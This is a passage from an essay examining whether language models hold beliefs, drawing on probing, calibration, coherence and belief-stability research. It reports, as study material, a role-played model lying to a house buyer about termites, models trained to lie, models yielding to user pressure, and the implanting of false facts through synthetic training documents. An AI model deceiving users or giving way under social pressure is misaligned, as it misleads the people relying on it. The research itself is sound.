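If researchers train a probe only on affirmative statements, both directions predict truth equally well, so the probe learns something like their sum. It then gets both negated statements wrong, although the general direction classifies all four statements correctly. In this example, the model has the right information about negated statements, but the probe learned the wrong direction because of its training data.

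A probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement classified 94% of statements on new topics correctly, and it did almost as well in German. It also distinguished lies from honest replies about 94% of the time, though that test included only 104 clear-cut replies. In one scenario, the prompt told Llama 3-8B to play an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and the model assured the buyer that it knew of no problem with bugs.

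Probes have done worse in other tests. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then tried the same kind of probe on statements that the models had written themselves in answer to trivia questions. Average accuracy was below 60%. They chose questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, assuming that it knew the answers but sometimes failed to give them. If it was guessing instead, there may have been little for a probe to find. *Did You Lie* reports that probes did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but much worse when the researchers had trained the model to lie.

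### Right answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Classifying single statements is a weak test of knowledge, because a model could sense that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

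They give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the researchers scored each answer by how likely Google's Gemma 2 was to write it, the right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs. When they asked Gemma whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, the right answer scored higher in five. When they used a linear probe of Gemma's hidden states, it scored higher in all eight.

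Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge *hidden* if a score based on a model's internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models with 7–9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, a probe of the models' internal states ranked answers 40% better, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

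The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when they added it by hand. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the samples had included the missing right answers.

The model resembles Egan's Lucille, who can't come up with the name Gretl but recognizes it at once. Here, however, a researcher's probe picks out the right answer, after training on about 2,000 questions with known answers, whereas the model's own scores got no such training. Ranking answers correctly also doesn't amount to believing the top-ranked one. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%, and the model still counted as having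 perfect knowledge. The definition averages over every paraphrase of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each to reduce computation. We therefore don't know whether the hidden knowledge is less sensitive to wording than the answers are.

### A model that said yes 1,200 times

Researchers should check whether they need a probe to find a belief before concluding that it is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models the premises of an argument and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually the addition or removal of a negation. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that accepted nearly everything in Hasan and colleagues' tests, said YES to all 1,200, so exactly half of its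 answers were right.

A linear probe of the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.96, which means a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers always tested the probe on a form of argument they had left out of its training, so the result doesn't just reflect memorized forms.

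However, the model's logit margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, already had an AUC of 0.89. The model usually gave valid conclusions a larger margin, but every margin was above zero, so every answer was YES. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it lowered the margins to centre on zero. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01.

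The same mechanism explained much of the prompt sensitivity in this task. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. But a different cut-off couldn't fix every failure. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, because it separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them.

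The probe's score partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds, since a probe still scored 0.82 without the premises. When the invalid conclusions merely swapped the roles of things in the valid ones, a probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model's internal states contained some information about whether the conclusion followed. The evidence comes from artificial arguments and a maze task, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

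Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. That is true of their logic task, but their explanation, a badly placed cut-off, can't account for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. That gap is in a score based on how answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. The tasks also differ, because judging a conclusion doesn't require recalling an obscure fact. Both groups find that the scores a model gives to possible answers contain more information than the answer it writes.

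A probe can also outperform a model's own answers by learning which answers tend to be right. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) found that probes beat the models' own answers by about 20 percentage points on questions about popular misconceptions, but by only 0.2 points on science and engineering questions. The paper also used questions about stereotypes, about half of which have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option 13–27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. Part of the probe's advantage may come from having learned how often that option is right, and that part would not be evidence of what the model believed in a particular case.

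### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model's answers might carry no information. Suppose a model says YES to four statements, two true and two false. The table gives invented logit margins and probe scores.

| Diagnosis | Measure | Madrid, Spain (true) | Canberra, Australia (true) | Barcelona, Spain (false) | Sydney, Australia (false) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
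| Miscalibrated | Margin | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| | Probe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Concealed | Margin | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| | Probe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Absent | Margin | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| | Probe | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If the model is miscalibrated, moving the cut-off to 5 makes all four answers correct. This supports the view that the model has the belief but expresses it badly, because the information reaches the scores that determine the answer. But the researchers chose the cut-off. In the logic task, they could set it at the median margin because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. A model can score Madrid above Barcelona without rejecting Barcelona, so we need other evidence of where the model's own cut-off lies, such as what it does when it has to choose a city.

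If the information is concealed, no cut-off on the margins separates true statements from false ones. The Canberra statement has a lower margin than both false statements, yet the probe separates true from false perfectly. This case gives the strongest support for saying that a model knows more than its outputs show, but the least reason to think that the model uses the information. A representationalist would want to find something else that the information affects.

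The third diagnosis does not support the claim that the model has a belief. In the maze task, the smallest model had to say whether an ant that followed a list of moves would end at a given point. On longer paths, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to decode. On short paths, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70. A linear probe could still miss information that the model represents in a more complicated way, and a model might work out the ant's position if it could write down each step. But until someone finds evidence of this, there is no reason to treat the model's YES as a belief, since it gives the same answer to every question.

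### Whether to believe the probe or the answer

These diagnoses describe where information gets lost, but people with different theories of belief can draw different conclusions from them. For example, they could disagree about what a model believes when it says Sydney but a probe of its hidden states indicates Canberra.

A representationalist would ask which internal state functions as a belief. If the state that the probe detects also leads the model to address parliamentary papers to Canberra, then the model believes that Canberra is the capital, and its answer "Sydney" fails to express that belief. If that state affects nothing, it is not a belief, even though the probe can detect it. The model may then believe that the capital is Sydney, if another state produces that answer and also guides its advice. Or it may have no belief about the capital, because no state plays the required role.

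For a dispositionalist, the probe's result is at most evidence of how the model would respond in untested cases. On this view, if the model says Sydney in quizzes but relies on Canberra when it gives advice, it is in between believing and not believing that Canberra is the capital. Qwen3-0.6B judged most arguments correctly after seeing four examples, which might have given it a new disposition or brought out one it already had. The order of its margins stayed largely the same with the examples, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed to judge the arguments. But a person who could tell that an argument was bad wouldn't normally need four examples before disagreeing with it.

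All 1,200 of Qwen3-0.6B's original answers were YES, so an interpretationist can predict them without ascribing beliefs to the model. Ascribing beliefs about the arguments becomes useful only when the prompt changes. Similarly, if a probe indicates that a model believes Australia's capital is Canberra, but the model says, advises and infers everything as if it were Sydney, an interpretationist has no reason to ascribe the Canberra belief, because it would not help predict the model's behavior.

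A defender of fragmentation could say that the model believes both, with one belief active in quizzes and the other when it gives advice, but they would need more evidence than the probe. Each row in Elga and Rayo's access table lists information that a subject can use in some situation, so information that only a researcher can extract doesn't belong in the table.

A conflict between a probe and an output is sometimes what we would expect from a model that has beliefs. The estate agent's prompt said that the house had termites and gave the agent a motive to hide them. If a probe then classifies the model's reassurance as false, the natural interpretation is that the model, or the character it is playing, is lying. No such motive explains why a model would say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Ren and colleagues identify a model's belief by what it says when no one is pressing it to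 mislead, so if it consistently said Sydney, their method would record that as its belief, whatever a probe found.

### Believing something or merely accepting it

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not be detecting belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, draw on Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer, for example, accepts in court that her client is innocent, even if she privately doubts it. What people accept varies with the setting and the stakes, whereas their beliefs stay much the same until they get new evidence.

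An accepted proposition can guide what a system does, apply to many subjects and fit with other things the system accepts, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like representation. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell acceptance from belief. A researcher who examined a lawyer only in court would find the same thing whether the lawyer believed the client's case or merely accepted it. Friedman and Duede raise the same objection about fragmented beliefs, since each context might bring out a different belief. They also worry that a probe may have learned to detect a property that mostly coincides with truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

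They conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour and observe a model in many kinds of conversation, varying the tools, information and stakes. They compare this to research on electric fish, which use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Biologists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. When they later watched the fish catch prey, they learned that prey produce a narrower signal, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

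This is a good objection to conclusions from a probe in one setting, but researchers can use probes in many settings. They could ask a model about a bridge's safety while it writes a story, while it plans a walk and while it advises an engineer, and check whether the probe's result changes with the model's recommendations. If both changed with the stakes but not with the evidence, that would suggest acceptance. Researchers also have to observe behaviour in many settings, because the lawyer's speeches in court don't reveal what she believes. Friedman and Duede admit that designing suitable data for such probes would be a research task, and they don't reject work on internal states.

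### Changing the hidden state

Millière and Buckner propose altering a model's hidden state to test whether the model uses what a probe detects. Bürger and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, and Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlations. According to Friedman and Duede, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have shown that altering hidden states can make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. This is evidence that the model uses what probes detect, at least when it judges statements.

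A successful intervention doesn't always show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Park and colleagues trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They then altered the model's hidden states so that the second probe's scores matched the first's, and the model's accuracy improved. This shows that the hidden states contained useful information and that changing them can change the answer. But the researchers copied the information from one place to the other themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had been using it.

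A more informative experiment would test how the model itself uses the information. Suppose the model names Sydney as Australia's capital in quizzes but recommends sending papers for Australia's parliament to Canberra. Researchers could shift its hidden state just far enough for the probe to classify "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false, then repeat both tasks along with some questions about Spain.

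| Hypothesis | Quiz answer | Advice about the papers | Answers about Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use what the probe detects | Sydney | Canberra | Unchanged |
| It uses it for advice but not in quizzes | Sydney | Another city | Unchanged |
| The shift disrupts the model generally | May change | May change | Change too |

The first result would mean that the probe had found information the model doesn't use when giving advice. The second would support saying that the model believes Canberra is the capital, at least when it gives advice. The researchers would still have to find out whether quizzes call up a contrary belief or interfere with the expression of this one. They could look for a state that favours Sydney and alter it. If only the quiz answer changed, that would fit Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory of separate stores.

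A large enough shift in a hidden state could produce almost any output, so the shifted state should resemble those the model enters in ordinary use, such as one copied from its processing of a statement it treats as false. Researchers should also try shifts of the same size in random directions, which shouldn't have the same effect. They should include tasks that never mention capitals, such as planning a visit to the Australian parliament. If the shift only made the word "Canberra" less likely, the model might still describe the right city without naming it, whereas a change in belief should alter the route it suggests.

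## Whether one underlying degree of belief predicts what a model does

A doctor who thinks that a patient probably has kidney disease will say so when asked, order a test, and perhaps accept a bet on the result. If we know how likely she thinks the disease is, we can predict all three. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief, could similarly predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They infer this latent belief from the model's outputs, since any one output may express it badly. One odd answer therefore doesn't rule out such a belief, but a model fails the test if its answers are mostly unrelated to one another.

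### Sixteen questions about each case

The questions cover three subjects, with 500 cases for each. In the first, the model reads a profile of an American patient and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and predicts which produced the higher average result.

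Three prompts about each case require the model to estimate how likely something is, once as a number, once as a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and once as a range. The other thirteen require a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the criterion to the model, and the other twelve present four decision rules in three framings each. The table shows one rule in all three framings, for a patient to whom the model assigns a 60% probability of having the disease.

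| Framing | Instruction | Why the model should act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 60% is above 33.3% |
| Costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as a needless screening | Not screening has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and screening 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points |

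Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's decisions follow a simple equation:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of belief

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). They are zero when p is 50% and rise with p. β measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. α and β together determine the model's threshold, the degree of belief at which it is equally likely to act or not.

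Suppose that β is 4 and the model's threshold for recommending screening is 33.3%, as instructed, which makes α 2.77. A belief of 60% has log-odds of 0.405, so the log-odds of recommending screening are 2.77 + 4 × 0.405 = 4.39, and the model recommends it about 99% of the time. Now suppose that the model is more cautious about bets, with a threshold of 70% for accepting one. It will accept a bet that this patient has the disease only 15% of the time, although it reports a belief of 60% and recommends screening. It will accept the same bet more than 99% of the time for a patient to whom it assigns a 90% probability of disease. Once an observer has learned that the model is cautious about bets, one degree of belief still predicts what it will do, including its seemingly contradictory responses about the first patient.

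Smolin and Wilder limit this flexibility because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule connecting it to the outputs were complicated enough. They require β to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. They also fix the scale by requiring the model's stated probability to equal the latent belief on average.

### How well the number predicts

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder first estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. Then, for each new case, they inferred the model's belief from its three answers about likelihood and used that belief to predict its thirteen decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5.

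The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. The weaker models scored much lower. They were more likely to act when their inferred belief was higher, but the connection was loose, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from one choice to the other at a threshold.

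For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed highly accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the framings and predicted choices in the third, and when they fitted it to two subjects and predicted choices in the remaining one. This partly meets Norby's demand that a proposed mental state explain more than the behaviour that led people to propose it. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, partly because these models responded differently to equivalent instructions. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Such framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

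In the best models, one of the sixteen answers, the stated probability, had by itself more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. The stated probability is therefore a good guide to what strong models will choose. This doesn't show that it measures a credence in the sense used by Keeling and Street, who doubted that current methods track whatever credences models have.

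Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one. If a model used one set of beliefs to state probabilities and another to make decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models. That counts against fragmentation between these two kinds of task, although a model's beliefs could still be fragmented in other ways.

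*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) provides a further check. Once we know what a rational agent believes, knowing its decisions shouldn't help us predict the truth any better. For example, if a model had the same inferred belief about two groups of patients, but the group it chose to screen had kidney disease more often than the group it didn't, its decisions would be drawing on information missing from that belief. Smolin and Wilder found only small violations in highly capable models, averaging less than 5% in relative terms.

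The results are less certain for weak models than for strong ones. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen of a model's answers, which excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

All sixteen prompts ask the model to reason before it answers, and that reasoning can differ each time. To measure its influence, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, with instructions that didn't ask for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability.

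About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from the reasoning already written. After one piece of reasoning, for instance, a model's answers about a patient might cluster around 30%, and after another around 55%. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would vary as much as answers that followed different ones.

In a second version they collected twenty pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. An observer predicted a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning, though those still helped. We would expect this if the weights give every conversation a similar starting point and a view then develops separately in each one.

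In the branching experiment, the stated probabilities and decisions shift together when the reasoning changes, even though the patient stays the same. This also counts against the objection that the sixteen answers agree only because they all depend on the same facts, such as the patient's age, with no belief connecting them. A sceptic can reply that the probabilities and decisions both follow from the written reasoning. After a statement that the disease is quite likely, a high number and a recommendation to screen are each natural continuations. Repeating the main experiment without written reasoning would show how much of the agreement depends on such text.

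### Confidence that doesn't match action

Earlier models often failed to act on the confidence they expressed. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them the odds on a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its stated or measured confidence favoured, and the GPT models mostly bet on the opposite side. GPT-4o had bet perfectly on a fair coin in a warm-up, so the models didn't simply misunderstand betting.

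If the models had learned something from the market price, that could explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and then sees a market price of 40% could reasonably lower her estimate. But if she settles anywhere between the two, say at 50%, the event still looks underpriced to her and she should still bet on it.

The bets weren't random either. Pal and colleagues had each model bet under two goals, one of which rewards caution, and the directions of its bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%. Something stable guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence the researchers had measured. In one of their measurements the model had to answer with a single letter, so it may have reasoned about the event only when betting. The branching experiment suggests that such reasoning could change its view.

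Two other tests gave milder results. In the first, models could use a search tool that always returned the right answer, but were supposed to use it only when unsure. Most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and measurement there was almost no connection. In the second, a user told the models they were wrong, and they were moderately more likely to stand by answers they were confident in. Asking the smaller models to state their confidence along with their first answer strengthened this pattern by almost 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1.

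Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods may measure confidence badly, or that the models may have no fixed internal confidence that guides what they do. They suspect that both explanations are partly right. Smolin and Wilder's results favour the first explanation for the strongest models, but the two studies differ. Pal and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation, showed them market prices, and compared their bets with the best possible ones. Smolin and Wilder tested mostly newer models and, in their main analysis, let each model have its own threshold for each question. A model reluctant to bet would therefore do badly in Pal and colleagues' study but could do well in Smolin and Wilder's.

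A threshold can't explain every mismatch between a model's confidence and its decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studied models that could decline to answer and were penalized heavily for wrong answers. A simple rule based on their stated confidence could have determined when they should decline, but they mostly kept answering. If a model answers at every level of confidence, β is close to zero and its degree of belief doesn't predict whether it will answer. The most likely cause is a trained habit of answering, which could override a belief or operate without one.

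Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. That makes stated confidence a worse guide to the truth, but not necessarily to the model's beliefs, since people can be firmly committed to falsehoods too.

Models are less reliable when they report why they chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple equation, fitted to each model's earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of its new ones. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one that mattered most in the equation only 61% of the time. The choices are still predictable, as Smolin and Wilder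 need them to be, but the mismatch means that a model's explanation is weaker evidence of what guided it than its choices are.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain 45% likely has made a mistake, because the two must add up to 100%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested less obvious rules of this kind on GPT-4 and three other models. For any events A and B,

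P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

Researchers asked the models for each probability separately, using 24 pairs of events such as cold and rainy weather. The models' answers tended to give a total above zero. Larger models came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths show that a perfectly coherent hidden belief could produce this pattern. They suppose that the model draws N samples from its underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior of strength b that favours 50%. Its average answer is then

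(N × θ + b) ÷ (N + 2b)

With N = 8 and b = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for B without A, and 50% for A or B, so that the first two add up to the third. The model will report 34%, 26% and 50%, and the first two reports will add up to 10 points more than the third. Every report is pulled towards 50%, and the pulls don't cancel because the comparison adds two reports and subtracts only one.

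On this account, incoherent reports are a problem of expression. But a model with no view could show the same kind of error. If it answered 50% to everything, the total would be 50 points too high. So we can't tell from the direction of the error whether there is a belief behind it. The error's size can help, as can whether the answers change sensibly from one event to another.

More recent models do better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them records from which they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is careful, and that its report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if not. It should then give the report a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the probability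 the model gave directly with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Other models had larger gaps, and Potash asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps changed with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging answers across several wordings would remove much of it, but Gemini's tended to persist. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had persistent gaps. In these three models, the persistent gaps were typically equivalent to about 7–9 points near the middle of the scale. Gaps that came only from noise in expression should not persist across wordings.

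Even the best results might not reflect a belief that existed before the question. The models reasoned before answering, so a model could have worked out the direct answer with the same calculation that Potash used to check it, which would make the two answers match. The models made almost no errors on artificial problems that stated every number, and the largest gaps came on complicated claims with purely verbal evidence.

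Coherence can also depend on whether the model's earlier answers are in its context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that estimates collected in different conversations often broke basic rules of probability, whereas stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. A model can adjust each new answer to fit the earlier ones when they are all in the same conversation.

The laws of probability also determine how beliefs should change with evidence. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, larger and more capable models with only pretraining come closer to the correct updates. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly correct updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often led to better results on later tasks.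 They infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are partly wrong, so updating exactly from them preserves the errors. Departing from the laws of probability may therefore improve results, but it makes it harder to tell which probabilities the model really holds.

### Exact and approximate coherence

Whether these results support a latent belief depends on how much coherence we require. The traditional argument for requiring full coherence is that incoherent beliefs can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If someone thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain 45% likely, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 45 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs her $1.05 and pays one dollar whatever the weather. Simon Goldstein argues that next-word predictors must be exploitable in ways like this.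 He reasons that choosing the words most likely to come next is structurally different from choosing what the probabilities and values of outcomes favour, so one can't always take the form of the other.

If Goldstein is right, better training won't make a pure next-word predictor perfectly rational. But he doesn't argue that the losses must be large, and a predictor could be exploitable while losing only one cent in every hundred dollars. A gap of two percentage points in its beliefs changes few decisions. If a patient should be screened when the risk is above 33.3%, the decision is the same whether the model's belief is 58% or 60%, but it changes between 32% and 34%.

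The same data can fail an exact test and do well on an approximate one. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to estimate how strongly 12 open models supported various statements, both alone and in conditionals such as "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway." In the logic they adopt, a conditional is true only if its second part is true, so it can't be more probable than that part. If a probe gives 93% for the conditional and 92% for "Oslo is in Norway", the pair breaks this rule, although moving each figure by half a point would fix it. No model satisfied all the rules of this kind for more than 0.21% of pairs on any subject. But the typical adjustment needed to satisfy them was only 1.5 points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical facts and 6.2 for definitions of words.

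The first result matters for whether a model is an ideally rational agent, but the second is more useful for predicting what it will do. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities. Still, the probabilities have to differ between cases in a way that predicts something, so approximate coherence isn't enough by itself.

### Beliefs under pressure

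Two people may both be 90% sure that a train leaves at noon, the woman because she has just read the timetable and the man because he vaguely remembers it. If a stranger tells them it leaves at one, the man will probably waver more than the woman. They started with the same degree of belief, so that alone isn't enough to predict how they respond.

Dies and colleagues tried to measure the difference in language models. They paired each statement a model believes with each of the other statements it doesn't disbelieve. A belief's graded stability is the share of those other statements for which the belief stays above the model's threshold for belief when the model takes the other statement as given. A belief that stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 other statements has a stability of 0.88. That was the typical average for city locations, compared with 0.71 for medical facts and 0.74 for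 definitions. Each belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability.

To test whether stability affects behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a user disagree with the model three times. Support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was typically only one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the data were compatible with no effect. This is at most modest evidence that a single probability for each proposition leaves out something about how a model will respond to a challenge. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 and early 2025.

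Pressure creates another difficulty, because a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily changed its belief. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed more of the consistency checks, which fits the trend in Smolin and Wilder's results. But MASK counts a statement that changes under pressure as a lie, whereas Dies and colleagues treat such changes as evidence about the belief's resilience. Both interpretations can be right for different prompts. For example, a motive to deceive someone buying a house isn't a reason to doubt what you know about the house. When a user simply insists, it is harder to tell whether the model has been persuaded or is giving in. To help distinguish the two, researchers could follow the challenge with a decision that depends on the fact and gives the model no reason to please anyone.

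Implanted facts allow a cleaner test, because researchers know when and how the model acquired them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe such facts by checking whether a model used the fact in related problems several steps away, whether it kept affirming the fact when challenged or told to scrutinize its answer, and whether probes found the fact represented like the model's other knowledge. Instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the weights usually produced only shallow belief. Training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often produced something that behaved much like ordinary knowledge, but less so when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. A model could affirm the fact after any of these treatments, so affirming it is weak evidence of how well the belief will hold up.

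### What would count against a latent belief

Smolin and Wilder's test covers a narrow part of what beliefs do. Each prompt describes a case and asks for one decision about one yes-or-no matter, so the results concern judgments that a model forms on the spot, not standing beliefs in its weights, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is. In the test, the strongest models now respond consistently to equivalent decision problems, but it doesn't measure whether they can reverse a fact or handle negation. It also doesn't cover long tasks, in which a model might have to keep the same view for hours while new information arrives.

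A sceptic could also accept every prediction and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk from age and medical history, report it as a number or a phrase, and apply all three framings of a decision rule. It would pass the kidney test, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. An interpretationist can reply, as with the thermostat, that we can predict the spreadsheet from its formula, but we have no formula for predicting whom a model will suspect in a game of Werewolf.

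Some results would count against the claim that one latent belief guides a model's behaviour. Suppose a model's three answers about likelihood predicted one another with a concordance of 0.9, and its decisions also predicted one another at 0.9, but the answers predicted the decisions at only 0.55. If that pattern held in new cases, two separate beliefs would explain it better than one.

Evidence should also affect all the outputs together. Suppose a new blood test raises a model's stated probability of kidney disease from 20% to 60%, and the model has instructions to screen patients when the probability is above 33.3%. If it still refuses to screen such patients, and its other decisions about them don't change either, the number it states isn't the belief that guides its choices.

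## Whether human inconsistency is of the same kind

People are inconsistent too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Defenders of model beliefs can argue from parity that if a certain kind of failure doesn't rule out belief in a person, it doesn't rule it out in a model either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, by the statistics blogger Jessica, a speaker makes a version of this argument when his audience objects to the word "beliefs". He answers that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask for them, and don't always explain what people decide. The strength of this answer depends on how similar human and model inconsistency are.

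### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg reported in 1941 on a survey that asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Not allowing the speeches amounts to forbidding them, yet 75% would "not allow" them and only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found the same asymmetry. Each person heard only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 21% of people would have opposed the speeches under one wording and tolerated them under the other.

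Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *The Meanings of ‘Yes’ and ‘No’. An Explanation for the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* concludes from later experiments that people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. If so, the wording affects how people express the attitude but not the attitude itself. Some defenders say the same about models.

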